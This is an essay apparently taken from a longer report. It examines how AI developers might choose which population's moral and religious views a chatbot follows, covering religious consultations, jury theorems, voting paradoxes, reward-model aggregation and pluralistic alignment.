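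The most public of these exchanges took place on 25 May 2026, when Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the Vatican's presentation of *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. Olah (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, asked the Church for help with the duty to the global poor, human flourishing and the nature of AI models. People have since used his line that these are not "questions a lab can answer" to summarize why companies turn to religion for moral guidance. In the speech, the line referred to human flourishing, including parents' worries about their children's minds. But Olah also said that what character an AI should have is more clearly a question for the humanities, religion, philosophy and society than for computer scientists.

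Another reason he gave for listening to outsiders is that every leading AI company has commercial and political incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. Religious critics can point out such a conflict only if they know what a company did with their advice. Anthropic's post doesn't name the groups it met or list what each of them asked for. Wingate says the consortium gave the company feedback on Claude's constitution and that he has no idea whether it will lead to any changes. If Anthropic published a list of requests and responses, as OpenAI did for its public survey, the groups and everyone else could check what it did with the advice.

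### Religion as a rule book

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, makes a more basic objection, that companies looking for moral guidance in religion tend to assume each religion contains a set of principles they can extract. He calls this the conventional view of religion as a "rule book" and says it best fits scriptural religions, in practice the Abrahamic ones (Judaism, Christianity and Islam). Training on extracted principles would favour those traditions and distort any tradition whose followers don't see it mainly as a system of ethics.

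Historians of religion give this some support. Tomoko Masuzawa, who wrote *The Invention of World Religions*, told Fauria that people who practised Buddhism and Hinduism did not see them as clearly bounded traditions until European scholars arrived. A developer who gives each "world religion" a say is using a list that outsiders drew up.

The question about the armed man partly supports Keane. A developer could copy the Catholic answer from a numbered paragraph of the Catechism, and al-Nawawi's rule is nearly as easy to extract. But the *Analects* gives a conversation about a sheep, and reducing it to the rule "conceal your relatives' crimes" would lose what Confucians have found in it, a view of how uprightness grows out of family life. Traditions passed on mainly through ritual or word of mouth would lose even more if reduced to rules.

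The consortium's conversion study shows the same difficulty. Its list of 14 groups omits Confucians, Daoists and followers of folk religions, and its prompt assumes that a person leaves one religion to join another. Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies contradicted that assumption. One reply, to a Hindu drawn to the Bahá'í Faith, described the change as a harmonious evolution and not a rejection of the past. The study's scale runs from staying to leaving, so it has no natural place for replies that describe doing both. The human raters and the judge model scored such replies differently, and the paper is inconsistent about which of them found the replies more encouraging.

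Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who studies Catholic social thought, worries about how AI combines what is extracted from different traditions. He says living traditions learn from one another organically, whereas AI "just throws it all together". The result may drift towards a middle position between traditions or favour Western religions.

Keane's objection is stronger against some uses of a tradition than others. Islamic jurists have spent more than a thousand years stating rules and arguing about them, so a model that reports their rulings on lying isn't forcing a foreign form on Islam, although the rulings are only part of the religion. The objection is much stronger against a developer who asks people from 15 traditions for their principles and trains a model on the ones they share. Anthropic's interest in how character forms is closer to Keane's view of religion. But a language model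 learns from text, so a practice can influence it only after someone has put it into words.

### When the user names a tradition

Many of these difficulties shrink if the user chooses the tradition. Someone who asks what Islam teaches about lying has named the reference, so answering from within that tradition neither proselytises nor erases anyone. The choice also changes how to judge the answer. Wingate says that once a model offers a Jewish user the Jewish perspective, the question is whether it was a good Jewish answer.

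Somebody still has to decide what a good Jewish answer is. *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) describes hyder.ai, a chatbot that Raza Merchant built on Shia Islamic sources because he found that general models lacked the context to answer a Shia Muslim accurately. When scholars disagree, the chatbot is meant to identify whose position it is giving, not present one opinion as binding on everyone. Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion, points out that a group that trains such a system also shapes how users understand the faith. A specialised chatbot has an obvious religious frame, but its builders still choose which authorities to recognise.

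A tradition's name may also be too broad to identify a single view. "Muslim" covers Sunni and Shia law, and Orthodox and Reform rabbis often disagree. "Catholic" could refer to the Catechism or to the 83% of American Catholics who want the Church to allow contraception. The safest approach is for the AI to say whose view it is reporting. It could tell a Catholic who asks about contraception that the Church forbids it, that the pope's own commission had advised otherwise, and that most American Catholics disagree with the ban. This answer is short and doesn't present the majority's opinion as doctrine.

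Models can also get a tradition wrong. Shi and Haupt's simulated philosophers became caricatures of their specialities, and a model that answers "as a Muslim" might become a caricature too. Models' knowledge of doctrine also doesn't improve steadily. The consortium has tested models on about 1,300 questions about Latter-day Saint history and doctrine, and Deseret News reports an unpublished result that new versions of Claude and Grok at first seem to know less about faith groups than the versions they replace. A believer who trusted last year's model on doctrine would have to check again after an update.

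The hardest cases are those in which a user mentions a faith without asking for its answer. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have a record that a user is Buddhist, and Wingate wonders whether it should then help that person be the best Buddhist they can be. Some users would welcome this. Others may be asking a chatbot because they have doubts they can't raise at their temple, and if it always answered from within their religion, it would never offer them another view. A Catholic who mentions Mass and then asks whether abortion is wrong might want the Church's teaching or a view from outside it, and the chatbot can ask which.

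## Choosing among the populations and combining them

Many users name no tradition and don't want a chatbot to ask about one. The default answer they get still follows some population's consensus, and a developer who wants to choose that population deliberately has to decide what the default answer is for.

A developer might aim for truth, and so look for the population most likely to be right. Philosophers are the obvious candidates, or perhaps the specialists among them. If eating meat is wrong, this developer wants the model to tell users so, however many people disagree. Another developer might care more about legitimacy, because they think nobody should shape the moral outlook of millions of people without a right to do so. They would favour the people who use the system or are affected by it, and would care as much about how those people reach a decision as about the decision itself.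 A third developer might aim for fair representation, so that people of every outlook can find their own view in the model's answers. Jains, who have avoided meat for more than two thousand years, would then deserve a mention even though they are a tiny share of humanity.

The aims conflict when the populations disagree. Philosophers are almost evenly split on whether eating meat is wrong, but suppose 80% of them came to think it was, while most of the public kept eating it. A developer who wanted true answers would probably have the model side with the philosophers. One who wanted legitimacy would ask who had authorised the philosophers to settle the question, and one who wanted fair representation would object to any answer that left out a large group. No compromise would satisfy all three developers, because they disagree about what counts as a mistake.

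### Whether a majority is likely to be right

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose that each of $n$ people, where $n$ is odd, answers a yes-or-no question independently and has the same probability $p$ of being right. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

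The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each voter's probability $p$ of being right is even slightly above one half, the probability $P_n$ that most of $n$ voters are right rises towards 1 as the group grows. If $p$ is below one half, $P_n$ approaches 0.

| Judges | Each is right | The majority is right |
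|---|---|---|
| 101, independent | 60% | 98% |
| 101, independent | 40% | 2% |
| 101, copying three independent authors | 60% | 65% |
| 101, sharing evidence that misleads one time in five | 60% | 80% |
| 10,001, independent | 51% | 98% |

If the judges copy three authors in roughly equal numbers, the group in effect has only three opinions. In the case of shared evidence, each judge is right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 20% of the time when it misleads, so adding judges never lifts the majority above 80%. A secret ballot doesn't prevent this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who never influence one another can still share evidence, a language or a method.

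Philosophers' opinions about God aren't independent. To see how much this matters, suppose they were, and that each philosopher had a 60% chance of being right. Each extra vote for atheism would then multiply the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. About 1,770 philosophers answered the question about God in the PhilPapers Survey, and atheists outnumbered theists by about 850. If we started from even odds, the odds in favour of atheism would become $1.5^{850}$ to one, a number with 150 digits, and hardly any atheist is that sure. If the same philosophers carried only as much information as ten independent people, the margin would shrink to about five votes and the odds to about eight to one. Nobody knows how many independent people the philosophers are equivalent to, so we can't work out from the survey total how confident to be.

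The 60% is also a guess. People who are right about most things can still be wrong about a particular kind of confusing question. Philosophy may contain many such questions, since a problem would probably not have stayed open for long if people's first impressions of it were reliable. Training might correct those impressions, but the tests of philosophers' expertise give only modest evidence that it does.

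The public's advantage is its size. The table shows that a majority of 10,001 independent people who are barely better than chance is as reliable as a majority of 101 who are each right 60% of the time. But most religious believers grew up in their parents' religion, so a country of a hundred million people may contain only a few independent judgements about God. And if philosophers and the public both met the theorem's conditions, their majorities would almost never disagree. Their majorities do disagree about God, so at least one group fails the conditions, but the theorem can't be used to tell which.

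Web text fits the theorem worst, because a few prolific writers and many copied pages can supply most of the answers. Copying isn't always harmful, though. If the three authors are each right only 40% of the time, the majority that copies them is right 35% of the time, compared with 2% for a majority of equally unreliable independent judges.

The row for judges who are usually wrong may apply to some moral questions. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, for example, polling more people would have made the wrong answer look more certain. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

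Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, make two further points against using the theorem to favour the public. The theorem can also be used to support a vote among experts alone. It also assumes that the question has a correct answer, while many people want to consult the public on moral questions because they doubt that there is one. The theorem may therefore apply to whether God exists but not to whether a painting is beautiful.

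A developer could combine the groups by giving more reliable people more weight. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, mention this option and cite work by Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush. For independent voters, the best weight is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the voter's probability of being right, so someone who is right 80% of the time should count about 3.4 times as much as someone who is right 60%. This works for weather forecasters, whose records anyone can check, but a developer would have to invent the values of $p$ for philosophers, and those values would determine the answer.

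### Who may decide for everyone

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that finding the true moral theory would not solve the problem. Reasonable people hold different beliefs about value, and even someone who had found the truth could probably not persuade everyone with evidence and argument. Building that theory into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel concludes that the task is to find principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair.

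He considers three sources for such principles. Different traditions may already support some of them, each for its own reasons, as many do with human rights. People might also agree on principles from behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Or they could vote on principles after public discussion.

Human rights won't help a model answer a question about free will. The veil of ignorance is more useful, although Gabriel doesn't apply it to a chatbot's philosophical answers. Someone who doesn't know whether they will be a Catholic, a Jain or an atheist has good reason to prefer a chatbot that describes each outlook fairly over one that presses any of them on its users. This is a rule about how to answer, and it doesn't make any population's answer the right one. The rule resembles what Americans asked for when Anthropic invited them to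 propose principles.

The more power an AI's answers have, the more authority its developer needs. Steingrüber and Baum think the best argument for democratic control is that it would prevent illegitimate coercion. That argument succeeds only if AI can coerce its users through its values, the coercion is illegitimate, a democratic procedure could justify it, and experts couldn't prevent it. An opinion about free will from one of several competing chatbots hardly coerces anyone. The same opinion would be more troubling from an AI tutor that every school in a country had to use. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining experts and the public, with safeguards against a monopoly. Competition may add more legitimacy than a vote would, at least if the competing models don't all give the same answer.

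A developer who hands the decision to society still has to make several choices first. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Seth Baum, 2020; not the Baum who wrote with Steingrüber) divides them into standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out those views) and aggregation (how to combine them). The AI can't make these choices by consulting people, because it would first need to know whom to consult and how. Similarly, women in the United States got the vote after men voted to give it to them.

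The consensus on whether it is wrong to eat meat depends heavily on who has standing. The animals have the most at stake and can't answer a survey. About a quarter of all people are under 15, and most polls leave them out. A developer who excludes animals and children has made a moral choice before the survey begins. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that other people could represent the interests of both groups, but someone would have to choose the representatives, and a farmer and an animal-rights lawyer would describe a pig's interests very differently.

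Seth Baum also finds a tension between two reasons for consulting everyone, that people deserve a say and that crowds give better answers. The second reason requires a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd, and a developer who has such a standard is no longer simply deferring to people's views.

Later writers disagree about how much damage this does. Conitzer and colleagues think that social choice theory, the formal study of collective decisions, can make AI systems fairer, more accurate and more widely accepted. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, reply that combining people's opinions still involves moral choices and makes them harder to see. They also cite Amartya Sen's condition that some decisions belong to individuals. For example, a person who thinks nudity is wrong may want their own phone to block it, whatever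 most people think. The condition suits philosophical questions because one user's answer about God doesn't stop anyone else from getting a different one. A default answer may follow some population, but the user should be able to override it.

Deferring to society also gives people a reason to manipulate its values. Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that someone could change a society's overall values to bias the AI systems that follow them. The Chinese state's influence on language models shows that a well-resourced institution can shift a model's answers through text, intentionally or not. A model that followed opinion polls would be harder to influence this way than one that followed web pages, but it would make the polls worth manipulating.

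### Why votes and averages can fail

Altman's "weighted average" of humanity's moral view makes sense for a question such as what share of their income people should give away, but much less sense for whether God exists. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, counting yes as 1 and no as 0 gives an average of 0.6. The model could treat this as 60% confidence that God exists, but perhaps nobody has that view, because everyone is sure one way or the other.

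Voting avoids averages, but the winner can depend on the voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. The table replaces the letters they use for the options with ethical theories.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | virtue ethics | deontology | consequentialism |
| 4 | virtue ethics | consequentialism | deontology |
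| 9 | deontology | consequentialism | virtue ethics |
| 4 | consequentialism | virtue ethics | deontology |
| 2 | consequentialism | deontology | virtue ethics |

A Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and consequentialism wins with 25 points. An instant runoff eliminates consequentialism because it has the fewest first places, then transfers its votes to those voters' second choices, and virtue ethics wins by 12 votes to 11. Comparing the theories in pairs produces a cycle: virtue ethics beats deontology, deontology beats consequentialism, and consequentialism beats virtue ethics. The ranked pairs method ignores the narrowest of these results, so deontology wins. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. A developer who says that a model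 follows "the people's choice" therefore has to say which voting rule was used.

Developers who train on preference ratings already use a rule for combining raters' judgments, usually without choosing it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard reward model, given unlimited comparisons, ranks replies as a Borda count would, by how often raters prefer each reply to a randomly drawn alternative.

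Scoring replies by how often raters prefer them to the alternatives rewards replies that few people dislike. Suppose that 45% of raters most want to read that God exists, 40% that God doesn't exist, and 15% that people disagree about it. If the first two groups put the noncommittal reply second, 55% of raters prefer it to "yes" and 60% prefer it to "no", so it gets the highest score even though it is the least popular first choice. This may help explain why tuned models so often begin by saying that a question is complex. It isn't obviously a bad result, since most raters prefer the noncommittal reply in each comparison.

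The effect of near-duplicates is harder to defend. Suppose that 52% of raters prefer a well-written "yes" to a well-written "no". Now add a clumsier "no", which the other 48% still prefer to "yes" but which everyone ranks below the well-written "no". "Yes" wins 52% of its comparisons. The well-written "no" wins 48% of its comparisons with "yes" and all of its comparisons with the clumsy version, an average of 74%. The well-written "no" now scores higher than "yes", although nobody has changed their mind about God. Language models often produce near-duplicates, so the number of versions of each answer in the training comparisons can influence which answer wins.

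Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to do well in head-to-head comparisons with any other way of answering. In its basic form, adding exact copies of an answer doesn't affect the result, although adding near-copies can. But if there are only two answers and people split 60/40, the model gives the majority's answer every time.

Votes on connected claims can also produce a contradiction. Take three people with different views of free will.

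| | Responsibility requires that one could have acted otherwise | Nobody could have acted otherwise | Nobody is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free will sceptic | yes | yes | yes |
| Libertarian | yes | no | no |
| Compatibilist | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, for connected claims like these, no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts every consistent combination of views, counts everyone equally and treats every claim by the same rule. Conitzer and colleagues cite this result when they discuss whether feedback from diverse people could make an AI system inconsistent.

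A model that followed this majority could tell one user that nobody could ever have acted otherwise and tell another that people are responsible for what they do. The developer could have the model follow the majority only on the premises and deduce the rest, but it would then deny responsibility, which two of the three people affirm. If it followed the majority only on the conclusion, it would have no agreed reason to give the user. It would do better to present whole positions that somebody could hold, explaining what a compatibilist thinks and why, and then doing the same for a libertarian.

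### Three ways to preserve disagreement

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways for a model to handle disagreement without reducing it to one answer. An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives the whole range of reasonable answers, ideally in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable. A *steerable* model faithfully adopts a viewpoint when asked. A *distributional* model gives each answer about as often as a target population does.

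Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that a scheme doesn't determine whose disagreement the model should preserve. They reviewed 70 works published up to October 2026 and found 29 that specified both a scheme and a population that researchers had measured. Some works covered more than one combination of the two, so there were 38 combinations. Of these, 18 matched a population's spread, 16 used steering and only four presented the range. None of the four checked the range separately for different countries or groups. Presenting the range best suits a user with an open philosophical question, but researchers have tested it the least.

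A model can match a population's overall spread of answers and still seriously misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the total exactly right at 50/50. If the groups were Christians and atheists and the question was whether there is life after death, that model would wrongly show most atheists believing in it and most Christians not.

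Steering has had mixed results. Models that imitated individual philosophers turned some of them into stereotypes, but models asked to answer as Germans or Chinese people gave answers somewhat closer to survey results from those countries. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models follow an organisation's way of making decisions and reach the same results. In one domain, models were about equally accurate in their results even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the process. A model could likewise reach the Catholic conclusion about lying for reasons that no Catholic theologian would give, and the user might notice only after asking about a slightly different case.

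Researchers have also trained models to present the range of views directly. In an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, models representing different communities each commented on a question, and another model merged their comments. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a single small model to produce several perspectives itself. This removes the merging step, where a perspective could get lost, but the trainers still have to decide which perspectives belong in the answer.

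Any definition of "reasonable" requires choosing a population again. Suppose a view qualifies if at least 5% of people hold it. In Pew's survey, 99% of Indonesians said that belief in God is necessary for morality, so an Indonesian version of the model would leave out the view that atheists can be good, while a Swedish version would include both sides. Scepticism about the external world would just qualify among philosophers, with 5.4% support. A developer could judge arguments instead of counting people, but then philosophers or the developer's own staff would decide what was reasonable.

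A better rule might include a view if it passes the threshold in any large population or if specialists defend it in print. This would keep both the public and the experts from excluding most minority views. But the answers could become very long, so the model would have to choose which views to explain in full, and people who hold the others might still feel ignored.

### Reasoning as people would on reflection

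All of these proposals start from what people think now. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that AIs should do philosophy humans would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in his own name. He describes philosophy partly as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. A philosopher proposes a principle, tests it against intuitions about particular cases, and revises one or the other until they fit together. People sometimes change their minds in the process, as in his example of someone who thought eating meat was fine and later decides it is wrong. A model that only copied people's current answers could not help them do this.

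If a chatbot reasoned this way, no population's current majority would settle its answers. Carlsmith is mostly concerned with safety. A highly capable AI might have to decide whether a new way of influencing people counts as manipulation when people can't assess the case themselves. He expects advanced AIs to become capable of human-like philosophy eventually, and he worries more about whether they will actually do it. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* also argues for optimism about the capability, because philosophy needs no experiments and AIs can plausibly imitate whatever lets humans make progress in it.

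But people might not all reach the same view on reflection. Carlsmith accepts this and compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" with "aligned to whom?", without taking a strong stand on either. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier proposed that an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and Seth Baum had made the similar objection that somebody still has to decide which people to include. A commenter on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* argued that being human-like doesn't narrow the possibilities much, since humans also produced the worldview of the Aztecs.

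There is also no good way to check the result. Researchers can grade an AI's old predictions about technology, but as Carlsmith notes, philosophy never provides that kind of feedback, and even a consensus among philosophers might be wrong. A company could therefore present its own opinions, perhaps sincerely, as what humanity would conclude on reflection, and nobody could prove otherwise. Deliberative polls come closest to a test, but they usually last only a weekend, so they give limited evidence of what people would conclude after longer reflection.

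Another commenter worried that AIs might overtake people in most fields while remaining poor at philosophy, and that by then it could be too late to stop. Carlsmith thinks that many philosophical mistakes are survivable, since people constantly make them and carry on, and that an AI that is unsure can often ask. A chatbot's mistake about meat would normally be survivable. His proposal seems most useful here as a standard for the model's arguments, which users can examine, and least useful as a reason to accept the model's conclusions.

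### One question in several parts

A developer can use different populations for different questions. "Is it wrong to eat meat?" contains several questions that call for different sources. Whether fish feel pain is a question for biologists. Philosophers are good at judging whether an argument from animal suffering to vegetarianism leaves out a step. It is much less clear that experts should decide how much an animal's life matters compared with a human custom, so the model should present a range of views, including religious ones. The public has a strong claim to be heard on the chatbot's conduct, including whether it should bring any of this up with someone who wants a recipe for beef stew.

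Steingrüber and Baum describe a similar division of labour, in which the public could identify the relevant considerations and experts could add any the public missed. On the question of eating meat, the experts' additions would matter a lot because the animals have no vote.

The weakness of this approach is that people disagree about which kind of question they face. Moral realists, who are the majority of philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey, may think there is a correct answer to how much an animal's life matters, so giving a range of views is evasive. Dhingra notes that one request can have several aims, some calling for one consistent answer and others for variety. Sorting the questions requires a philosophical judgement from the developer too, but it is a more limited one than deciding whether eating meat is wrong, and the developer can publish it.

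Naming the population in the answer would also let the user see these choices. A model might say in one or two sentences that in a 2020 survey of mostly English-speaking philosophers, 48% thought it permissible to eat meat and 45% favoured vegetarianism or veganism, that Jain teaching forbids meat and most Christian churches allow it, and that the main argument against eating meat is the suffering of farmed animals. A user who doesn't trust philosophers' judgment can ignore the survey result, and anyone can check the figures. If the user then asks for the model's own view, the model can give one with its reasons and, if most people don't live by that view, say so.

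The model still has to choose which populations to name, and an answer that named only philosophers would favour them even if every figure were correct. For many questions there are no good figures, and a model should report that instead of estimating them from simulated people. Percentages can also influence users. Someone who reads that 67% of philosophers are atheists may think that settles the question, especially if the answer omits that most philosophers of religion are theists. Researchers could measure this by giving people the same arguments about God with and without the survey results and comparing how much their opinions change.
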